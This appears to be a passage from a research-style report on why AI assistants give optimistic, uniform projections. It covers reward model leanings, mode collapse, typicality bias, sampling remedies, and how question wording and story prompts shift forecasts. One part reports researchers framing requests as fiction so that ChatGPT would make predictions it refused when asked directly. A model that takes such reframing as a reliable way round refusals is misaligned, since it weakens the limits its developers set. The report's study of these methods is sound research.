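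The study also compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. Visitors ranked "Technology" around 48th out of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it around 634th on average. "Computer" was around 96th for the visitors and 1,353rd for the models. The models' highest-ranked items were mostly feelings and ideals, such as unconditional love, hope and happiness. This is weak evidence against preference training as the source of the enthusiasm for AI that Trabelsi and colleagues found, because the site's visitors are not a representative sample and judging the greatest thing ever is very different from estimating a salary.

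### Book reviews before and after post-training

Reviews are closer to projections than single words are, because they are whole texts that can be favourable or unfavourable. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) collected ten human reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads. They had five language models write up to ten reviews of each book, and software labelled every review as positive or negative. The table shows how many books had an average above 0.95, where 1 means that every review was positive.

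| Reviewer | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, the same base model trained on example answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, the same base model after preference training | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The figures show both optimism and uniformity in the reviews, because when a book's reviews are all positive, there is no disagreement among them. The base model's reviews stayed close to those of the human reviewers, which is the clearest sign in these studies that post-training adds a positive tilt that the training text alone does not produce.

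Wu and colleagues conclude that preference training reduces diversity the most. But Vicuna, which was fine-tuned only on example answers, already gave almost entirely positive reviews to a far larger share of books than the base model did. Vicuna and Llama 2 chat were also trained on different data, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and later ones may review books differently.

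Kind reviews also don't necessarily imply optimistic forecasts. A reviewer can praise a novel and still expect it to sell badly, and an assistant that reviews books kindly might be realistic about a bakery's prospects. Inferring optimistic projections from kind reviews is most convincing if the people comparing answers like good news of every kind, which the study did not test.

The same narrowing towards what people like can be an improvement. Wu and colleagues also compared solutions to programming problems. The models used a narrower range of methods than people did, but their solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human one. Someone comparing two programs can run them to see which one works, but someone comparing two projections for a bakery may go by how encouraging they sound.

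### Differences between model families

If preference training alone explained the tilt, it should push different models in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama compared base and chat models and found opposite shifts in Llama and Qwen, although the shifts were in overclaiming rather than optimism. Post-training also differs between developers in its example answers, the people who compare answers, and how much those people reward agreement with the user.

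Reward models trained on the same preferences can still give different rewards. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and a 2026 study by Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They gave ten reward models 54 versions of questions about the best and worst things ever. On the positive questions, reward models built from Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than those built from Google's Gemma. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher than the Llama-based ones.

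The researchers traced the difference to the base models, whose word probabilities showed the same pattern before any post-training. They then trained new reward models from both families on identical preference data, and the difference persisted. Training on text therefore affects an assistant twice, through the model developers start from and through the reward model that scores its answers.

Both leanings are positive, so neither makes a model more optimistic than the other, but they might affect which good outcome it describes. A Llama-based reward model could score a story higher if the bakery opens a second branch, and a Gemma-based one could score it higher if the neighbours work together to save the bakery. This is a guess that extends findings about single words to whole stories.

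## Why repeated requests return similar futures

Rewarding an assistant for good endings would make its stories about the bakery more cheerful, but it would not make them all about the same famous loaf, so the repetition needs a further explanation. The word "similar" also covers three different patterns.

If the baker asks one assistant about her shop on ten different days and nine of the answers involve a loaf that becomes famous online, one model is repeating itself. If she instead asks ten companies' assistants once each and nine mention the loaf, different models are producing similar projections. Projections can also vary in detail but share an ending, like the stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected for 236 countries.

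A model can give the same answer repeatedly even when other models give different ones. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of its answers were 42. Assistants from five other model families also favoured particular numbers, which were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. Someone who wanted variety would get much more of it by asking a different assistant than by asking GPT-4o again.

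### Similar answers to open questions

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that a model gives similar answers to repeated requests and that different models give similar answers to the same request. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. Software converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum.

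When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers to the same request, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

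In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the comparison with unrelated requests sets too low a baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored such pairs from the original data, the median score was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8.

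Some of the similarity remains under this stricter test. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, and 61% of the pairs it produced still scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The difference is real but much smaller than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 suggests.

Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The omission matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the metaphor might appear nearly as often in answers from a hundred human writers as in a hundred chatbot answers.

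The metaphors for time also show that a summary can misdescribe how uniform answers are. Jiang and colleagues plotted the models' answers and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read 2,150 of the original answers and record what each compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%, along with many rarer comparisons. The answers were more concentrated on a single idea than the plot suggested, but they also included far more than two ideas. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other subjects may produce less repetition.

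### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the repetition to the people who compare answers during preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in the training data typicality bias, and they model it by splitting the reward into two parts:

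reward = usefulness + α × log(old probability)

The old probability, from before preference training, serves as a measure of how familiar the text is. The number α says how much familiarity adds to the reward. Putting this reward into the last section's formula for preference training, where β is the strength of the penalty for change, gives

new probability = old probability^γ × exp(usefulness/β) / Z, with γ = 1 + α/β

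If several answers are equally useful, the middle factor is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their relative odds. Those odds then depend only on the old probabilities raised to the power γ. Because γ is above 1 whenever people favour familiar text at all, common answers gain share at the expense of rare ones, an effect known as sharpening.

The table shows the result of applying a power of 2, which corresponds to α = β, to two starting models. The calculation treats each kind of ending as a single answer and assumes that people find all three equally useful.

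| Ending | Hopeful model, before | Hopeful model, after | Gloomy model, before | Gloomy model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 46% | 10% | 2% |
| Mixed | 35% | 36% | 20% | 7% |
| Bad | 25% | 18% | 70% | 91% |

Squaring the hopeful model's shares of 40%, 35% and 25% gives 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, and dividing each by their sum gives the new shares. Good endings gain because they were already the most common, and bad endings gain in the gloomy model for the same reason. Sharpening therefore makes a model more uniform, but it makes the model more optimistic only if its most common ending was already happy.

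This suggests a way to distinguish sharpening from a reward for good news. In the last section, a mild preference for good endings raised their share from 10% to about 37% in the same model, whereas sharpening cuts it to 2%. Researchers could choose a subject on which a base model mostly writes bad endings, such as a shop in a besieged city, and check whether the finished assistant writes more bad endings or fewer.

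The test would need care because the formula applies to whole answers rather than to kinds of ending. A base model might write six successful plots, each 10% of the time, and one failure 40% of the time, so that 60% of its stories end well. Squaring gives each success a weight of 0.01 and the failure a weight of 0.16, which reduces the share of good endings to 0.06/0.22, or about 27%. A researcher who counted only endings might wrongly conclude that people had rewarded bad news, when they had rewarded the most familiar story.

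To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues used a public dataset of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This is good evidence that α is above zero, but weaker evidence that raters prefer familiar text just because it is familiar, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and familiar wording may actually be more helpful. The estimates can't go directly into the formula for γ, because they use the average probability per token and a particular rating scale.

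Sharpening can explain why models agree, but only if they already favour the same kind of ending. For example, two models might both produce three kinds of ending in shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. If both sharpen by a power of 2, the chance that one story from each has the same kind of ending rises from about 35% to 37%. If the second model instead starts with the shares reversed, so that bad endings are its most common, the chance of a match falls from 32% to 29%, even though each model repeats itself more. The random-number test, in which models favoured different numbers, looks like this second case. Where models converge, Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and training on other models' output as possible reasons, but the companies do not publish enough detail to settle the question.

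### Describing a spread of outcomes

A model that always gives the same answer may still have information about the alternatives. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30% probability, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%, though this was easy because the prompt contained those figures.

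Their harder test used 100 questions with five possible answers from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, and the researchers pooled the answers. In the other, it estimated in one call what share of the public would choose each answer. The error, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey, was 46% for the pooled personas and 22% for the single estimate. In a trial that repeated each combination of persona and question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of the combinations.

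The baker could use this difference by asking how many of a hundred bakeries like hers will be growing, getting by or closed in three years. The answer may include outcomes that would not appear in a hundred separate stories. But the three figures may be wrong. An error of 22% is still large, and a model that overestimates stock returns may also overestimate the number of growing bakeries.

Jang and colleagues also examined where the problem begins. They had several models sample from five simple distributions, both before and after post-training, and measured the same kind of error.

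| Model | Stage | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | Base model | 24% |
| | After example conversations | 32% |
| | After preference training | 41% |
| | After practice on checkable problems | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | Base model | 20% |
| | Base model with further training, mainly on code | 17% |
| | Chat assistant | 54% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 20% |
| | Chat assistant | 45% |

OLMo-2, whose developers have released the model from every stage of training, got worse at each stage. Training Qwen2.5 further on ordinary text and code did no harm, so the cause seems to be training on instructions rather than training in general. Mistral's error more than doubled, even though its developers describe a process without training on human preferences. Typicality bias among the people who compare answers therefore can't explain Mistral's result, although example conversations may carry a similar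 bias.

Jang and colleagues suggest that scoring answers one at a time makes it optimal to repeat the best one. That suits a baker who asks once for a prediction, but not one who asks repeatedly and treats the answers as a range of possible futures.

### The same strategy for different companies

Projections for a business usually assume that it will follow some strategy, and models repeat themselves there too. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, an article for Harvard Business Review, had seven models choose between opposing strategies, with 50 runs for each choice. The seven tensions were:

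- exploring new markets or exploiting existing ones
- centralising or decentralising authority
- short-term or long-term performance
- competing or collaborating
- radical or incremental innovation
- differentiation, which means offering something distinctive at a higher price, or commoditization, which means competing on cost
- automating work or using technology to augment the workers

Almost all the models chose differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They differed substantially only in choosing between exploration and exploitation. Romasanta and colleagues call this "trendslop", because the choices follow management fashion instead of the company's circumstances.

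They then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT-5 to see whether a different prompt would help. They reversed the order of the options, told the model that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. On differentiation and augmentation, no change reduced the share of the usual answer by more than 2%. On the other five tensions, changes to the prompt generally moved the answers by 22%, either towards or away from the usual choice. Most of this came from reversing the order of the options, which made the usual answer 19% less likely. That offers a manager little reassurance, because the order of the options has no bearing on which strategy is better.

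More than 15,000 further trials varied the company and the amount of detail given about it. The companies included technology startups, banks, hospitals and a traditional construction firm, and the descriptions ranged from a one-line label to a detailed account. This context moved the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions.

Romasanta and colleagues expect a neutral adviser to split evenly between the options, which is too strict because an adviser who knows nothing about a company might sensibly recommend the long term every time. The small effect of context is more troubling, since a bank and a startup often need different strategies, but the article does not establish which choice would have been right for each company. The labels may also have influenced the result. "Commoditization" sounds like something that happens to a failing business, and Romasanta and colleagues suspect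 that models respond to such connotations. Repeating the trials with "compete on price" would show how much of the preference depends on the word.

When ChatGPT was free to avoid the choice, it often recommended both options, which the article calls the "hybrid trap". A projection with the same flaw would describe a bakery that sells both the finest and the cheapest bread in town. This future fails the internal consistency test for scenarios and hides the decision the baker has to make.

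### Asking for several futures at once

The easiest remedy is to request several answers together. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for five responses with their probabilities, for example, a method they call Verbalized Sampling. They reason that a model asked for one story gives the most typical reply, which is a stock story, but that the typical reply to a request for a set with probabilities is a varied set, because the lists and distributions in the training text are varied.

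The method was tested on creative writing with models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Software scored the variety of the answers from 0 to 100, and people rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Stories, software score | Stories, human rating | Jokes, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per request | 22.2 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five answers in a list | 29.6 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
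| Five answers with probabilities | 34.7 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement that people noticed came from asking for a list. They noticed an improvement in stories only when the request also mentioned probabilities. Asking for "another" story in the same conversation, as Lantta did with descriptions of 2050, scored lower on the software's measure than asking for five at once (26.0 against 29.6). Larger models gained more variety from the method than smaller ones. The basic version reduced quality slightly, though less in larger models, and asking the model to reason first removed the loss.

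The benefit of asking for probabilities is disputed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% when asked plainly and 93.8% with probabilities. The result suggests that most of Verbalized Sampling's benefit may come from asking for a list, though listing answers to a factual question is very different from writing stories.

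The probabilities can also be misunderstood when the model is writing projections. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a story about a bear who teaches at a woodland school has a probability of 0.12. Because the story is fictional, the number can only mean how likely the model is to write it. But if the baker receives a story in which her shop closes, marked 0.12, she will naturally read the number as a 12% risk of closing. She should say whether she wants the probability of the story being written or of the event happening.

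Rewording a request for a single answer can also increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model to think of what most language models would write and then do something different. All five raised the measured variety of the answers. With the most effective rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas, weighted by how often each appeared, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and chance could explain that increase, so much of the extra variety may have been in the language of the answers rather than their ideas.

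### Temperature and fine-tuning

Raising the temperature can reverse the sharpening of individual token probabilities. At a temperature of T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before sampling. If the three bakery endings were single tokens, a temperature of 2 would exactly reverse a power of 2 and turn 46%, 36% and 18% back into 40%, 35% and 25%.

A story, however, consists of hundreds of tokens, and raising the temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely at each step. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They found that a few sensible continuations usually have most of the probability, while the other sensible ones are scattered among a very large number of bad ones. Raising the temperature moves probability away from the most likely continuations, but much of it goes to nonsense. Cutting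 off the least likely tokens removes some of the nonsense, but also many good alternatives.

Longer outputs lose more variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for an idealised case in which every sensible token ranks above every bad one and the probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If the output must almost always be sensible, each point where the text could branch removes at least about half of the available variety. After ten such points, at most about a thousandth remains (½¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). Real text does not follow these assumptions exactly, but longer sequences also lost more variety in their tests with random digits.

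For some models, the temperature can't be set high enough to produce the requested distribution. Jang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o could need a temperature near 17 to produce the 70% and 30% split they requested, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

Developers have another option, which is fine-tuning: further training on a smaller set of examples. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure uniformity by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match, or by how similar they are on average. They divide the model's figure by the figure for people:

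R = chance that two of the model's answers match / chance that two people's answers match

An R of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and an R of 2 means it has half as many effective choices as they do. In the last section, a preference for good endings raised the chance of a matching pair of bakery stories from 35% to 56%. If people's stories had the original mix, R would be about 1.6.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small assistants from Google and Alibaba on three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of them had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four, so in some cases the model's solutions were more varied than people's. Fine-tuning on human answers moved R towards 1 from both directions, and more examples brought it closer. These results count against the idea that language models are inherently uniform.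 More preference data would not have the same effect if people really prefer familiar text, because extra comparisons would only measure that preference more precisely.

They also prove that a model which predicts human answers well enough must have about the right variety:

|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √D(people, model)

C is the chance that two answers match, and D is the distance measure defined in the last section, averaged here over people's answers. If D is 0.01, for example, the two chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

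A model's stories can be as varied as they should be and still be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A model whose bakery stories are 25% good, 35% mixed and 40% bad has the same C as one whose stories are 40% good, 35% mixed and 25% bad, so R alone can't distinguish them. The choice of training examples can also skew the outlook, since a model fine-tuned on thousands of business plans might learn to write about cafés, wholesalers and wedding cakes in realistic proportions but have nearly all of them succeed.

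### Counting endings

Embedding scores are a poor guide to whether a set of projections covers different outcomes. A story in which a famous loaf saves a bakery and one in which the craze for the loaf passes and the bakery closes may share most of their words and score as very similar. Two stories in which the bakery does well, one about a baking school and one about a hospital contract, may score as quite different. The first pair is more useful to someone deciding whether to sign a lease, because it includes both success and failure.

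A more direct method is to count the distinct endings. Before collecting any stories, a researcher would list the possible endings, such as the owner keeping the shop but dismissing the staff. Readers who did not know where each story came from would then sort them by plot and, separately, by ending. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly recorded what each metaphor compared time to, rather than relying on embeddings.

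An effective number summarizes the counts of plots or endings. It is 1 divided by the chance that two stories match in that respect. Suppose a model writes a hundred stories, divided equally among ten plots, and the bakery prospers in ninety and closes in ten. The effective number of plots is 10. For endings, the chance of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the effective number is only 1.2. A measure of plots would rate this model as highly varied, even though its stories give the baker little more to plan with than if they all ended the same way.

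The effective number should appear beside the share of each ending, because it would also be 1.2 if ninety of the bakeries closed. Running the same count on stories from one model, from several models and from people would distinguish repetition within one model from agreement between models. It would also provide the human comparison that the studies of metaphors lack.

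## How the wording of the request changes the projection

The way a baker asks about her shop's future can partly determine the answer. Suppose she writes a page about the bakery's rent, takings and competitors, and sends it to an assistant five times with a different question each time.

| Question | What the wording does |
|---|---|
| How will my bakery succeed? | Presupposes success and asks only for the route |
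| Will my bakery succeed? | Names the good outcome and invites a yes |
| How likely is my bakery to fail? | Names the bad outcome |
| Describe my bakery in three years. | Asks for a story, without a probability |
| How will my bakery do if nothing changes? | Fixes a premise |

Rewording a request about the same situation should change the estimate only if the new wording adds evidence or alters the event being estimated. For example, "the landlord has just doubled the rent" adds evidence, and "if nothing changes" alters the event by excluding futures in which the rent goes up. Asking for the probability of failure instead of success does neither, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%.

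It can be hard to tell whether a rewording changes the question. "Will the bakery do well?" and "Will the bakery stay open?" sound alike, but a shop can stay open and lose money. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of models' answers to moral dilemmas, argues that different answers to two paraphrases are not evidence of a fault if the paraphrases can fairly be read differently. A question and its negation make a better test, because the answer to one should determine the answer to the other.

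"How will my bakery succeed?" can't be tested this way because it doesn't ask for a probability. It assumes success, so a reply about bankruptcy would reject the question instead of answering it. If a hundred replies all end well, the wording is the cause, and the replies are no evidence that the model is optimistic.

Models don't always respond correctly to real evidence either. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models progressively stronger evidence for or against an outcome, and the estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. An answer may therefore be wrong whether or not it changes with the wording.

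### Questions that invite a yes

Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models for this bias on 7,602 passages from legal documents in English, German and Polish. For a contract clause, the neutral question offered "Valid" and "Void" as answers. The other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree…?" and "Do you disagree…?", and allowed only yes or no.

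In English, all five models chose "valid" less often when asked to agree with it, whereas models that acquiesced as people do would choose it more often. The table converts Braun's counts for the 3,394 English passages into percentages.

| Model | Neutral question: chose the first option | "Is it…?": yes | "Do you agree…?": yes | "Do you disagree…?": yes | Last two added, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
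| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% | 98% |

Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no" in English, whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

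The "disagree" questions do not support that conclusion. A consistent model that agrees with 40% of the statements should disagree with the other 60%, so its "yes" answers to the two questions should add up to 100%. They add up to at least 120% in four of the five models, which shows a lean towards "yes". The fifth, GPT-4o, is close to consistent. Answering "no" to the "disagree" question corresponds to choosing the first option, but Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times a model had chosen the second, and so reached the opposite conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,915 times. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times, which Braun counts as a rise from 479.

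The neutral question is also an imperfect standard, because it always listed its options in the same order, and Romasanta and colleagues found that the order of options can sway a model's choice. The safest conclusion is that changing the form of a question changes the answers a great deal, but without a simple preference for yes or no. This evidence comes from one-word judgements of legal texts, and business plans may produce a different pattern.

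In English, every model answered yes more often to "Don't you agree…?" than to "Do you agree…?", by 4 to 8 percentage points. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) raises a similar concern that "Is it not correct that…?" can encourage agreement. It pairs "Is it true that…?" with "Is it false that…?" to keep the wording balanced. For the same reason, the baker should avoid asking "Won't my bakery do well?"

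Older evidence from forecasting suggests that models lean towards answering yes. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), twelve models gave events an average probability of 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The evidence is weak because, with 31 questions, luck alone typically moves the share of events that happen by about nine points. This lean would differ from optimism because, like overclaiming, it would also raise the estimate for "Will my bakery close?"

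### Checking answers against each other

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, apply the idea behind OptimismBench's paired questions to a wider set of logical relations. Four of their ten checks are especially relevant to wording:

- **Negation:** the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.
- **Paraphrase:** two questions with the same meaning get the same probability.
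- **Consequence:** if one event guarantees another, it is not the more probable of the two.
- **Condition:** the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, equals the probability of both.

They measure a contradiction by the profit it would guarantee a bettor. Suppose a model gives the bakery a 70% chance of staying open and a 45% chance of closing, and will trade at those odds. A bettor sells the model one ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if the bakery stays open, and another for 45 cents that pays $1 if it closes. She collects $1.15 and pays out $1 either way, so she makes 15 cents.

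The published measure assumes a market in which each trade moves the price. For an event with probability *p* and its opposite with probability *q*, it gives

violation = −2 log(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The bakery estimates of 70% and 45% score 0.024, which is above the 0.01 at which a pair fails. Estimates of 50% and 60%, which add up to ten points more than 100%, score roughly 0.01. Estimates of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, but they score 0.057 because errors near certainty count for more.

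OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons before answering, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks built from questions on forecasting websites. Asking about the opposite event therefore led to only slightly more failures than ordinary rewording. Some of the failures in both groups may be noise, since a model can also give different answers to an identical question. A user would need to repeat each wording several times before attributing a difference to the wording.

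Consistent answers can still be wrong, so Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters' consistency violations with their Brier scores. Lower is better on both measures. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on questions written from news articles. The condition check tracked accuracy more closely, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the same two sets. The researchers also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to agree with its answers to related questions. It became more consistent on the checks they had built it to pass, but not reliably more accurate.

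### Premises, time horizons and three cases

Adding "if nothing changes" to a question can make a correct answer misleading. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a bakery's rent stays the same. The bakery has an 80% chance of surviving if the rent stays the same and a 40% chance if the rent goes up. Its overall chance of survival is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%. An assistant that answers 80% is correct about the case where nothing changes, but the figure is 16 points too high for a baker deciding whether to sign a lease.

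A fixed premise can also make a projection gloomy. In *I Asked AI to Describe Earth in 2100*, Olsen asked five assistants to describe the planet after continued fossil-fuel use, consumption and inaction. All five described a bleak world, and in DeepSeek's version a woman wakes in a sealed apartment because the air outside is unbreathable. When the premise was that people "actually get it right", all five described a pleasant world, and DeepSeek wrote about a man who walks to work past community orchards. This was an informal test for a video, but it shows that a premise can completely determine whether a story is hopeful. The test didn't measure which future the models would rate as more likely.

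Forecasts should also change with the time horizon. If one bakery in five closes every year, 80% survive one year, 51% survive three and 33% survive five. A model's forecasts are inconsistent if they give a bakery a higher probability of surviving five years than three, because a shop that lasts five years has also lasted three. Comparing these probabilities is an example of the consequence check, which o1-mini failed on 27% of the website questions, although those questions were not all about dates. A prediction that the bakery will "one day" open a second branch is worse than one with a fixed date, because there is no date by which it can be checked.

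A request for a best, a base and a worst case guarantees at least one bad outcome. It also fixes the mix of endings in advance, so that mix can't reveal whether a model is optimistic. Optimism is better judged from the base case, which a reader will probably treat as a forecast and can compare with the base rate. The worst case may be too mild, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, where GPT-4o's low and high figures for stock returns were too close together. Scenarios in a set should also differ in structure, and three cases with the same plot and different sales figures do not.

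### Asking for a story

A story about the future must include an outcome. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, therefore asked for stories to obtain predictions that ChatGPT often refused to make. In mid-2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training text then ended in September 2021, about events in 2022. A direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked who was most likely to win. A narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times.

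| Award | GPT-4 named the winner when asked directly | GPT-4 named the winner in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the improvement came from getting GPT-4 to answer at all. For Best Actor, it gave a single name in only 26 of its 100 direct replies, and 19 of those were right. In the other 74, it declined to choose or gave several names. The table also covers only five outcomes, however many times the researchers repeated the prompts. GPT-3.5's stories also usually named the same winner, but 83% of them gave Best Supporting Actor to the wrong man. Asking for a story can therefore make projections more uniform without making them more accurate.

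Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI had discouraged ChatGPT from making predictions that people might use for gambling or financial advice. A request for a scene looks like creative writing, so it may not trigger the refusal. It also makes naming a winner the natural continuation, since a presenter who opens the envelope would be expected to read out a name. Both models refused every direct request for inflation and unemployment figures, but they gave a figure for every month when asked for a speech by Jerome Powell, then the chair of America's central bank.

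These speeches also show that a model may use evidence poorly when asked for a story. When the researchers added to the prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine and that Western countries were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas, the inflation figures in Powell's speeches became lower and less accurate. GPT-4's middle estimates were then below actual inflation, an optimistic error from consumers' point of view. One episode cannot show that asking for a story generally makes projections more optimistic.

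Stories that models write about the future may follow the conventions of fiction. Text collected before 2029 cannot contain a genuine report from that year, so the nearest examples are novels, films and predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) tentatively suggests that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. If newer models do the same, a story about the bakery may end happily, as GPT-4's plots so often did, while a story about society in 2100 may include the disasters of science fiction. To test this, researchers would need to give a model the same plans as both story requests and forecast requests, and compare the outcomes.

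Newer models do not seem to forecast better when asked to tell a story. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, supplying the same news summaries with a direct prompt and a narrative one. The narrative prompt asked for a script in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, talk on the day the answer becomes known. Most models did worse with it. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, although a large Qwen model improved slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. These models generally answered direct questions, so there were few refusals for the narrative prompt to prevent. Lu also had to state in the prompt that the two forecasters are never wrong, because in some scripts they otherwise lamented a failed prediction.

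*Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, extends the method to politics. Its author asked for a scene set in January 2026, in which a central-bank economist reviews the data for 2025 after either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Across 500 trials per model and measure, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok all projected better results under Harris. The gap in economic output per person was $388 for GPT-4o and $802 for Grok. Claude and Gemini refused, so the story format does not always prevent refusals.

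Changing the winner of the election changes the prompt's premise, so a gap between the two versions is not in itself a bias. Repeating the prompt 500 times shows that the gap is stable, but not that it is correct, which cannot be checked against real events because only one of the two candidates took office. The post has no direct prompts and does not check accuracy, so it does not replicate Pham and Cunningham's comparison.

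### Instructions for better forecasts

Users often add instructions such as "think step by step", hoping for a better answer. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 variations on a plain forecasting question. They tried each variation on four models, using 100 questions about events that the models could not have read about in training. The table shows how some of the variations changed the Brier score; negative numbers are improvements.

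| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning, a formal method of updating probabilities | +0.030 |
| Propose answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

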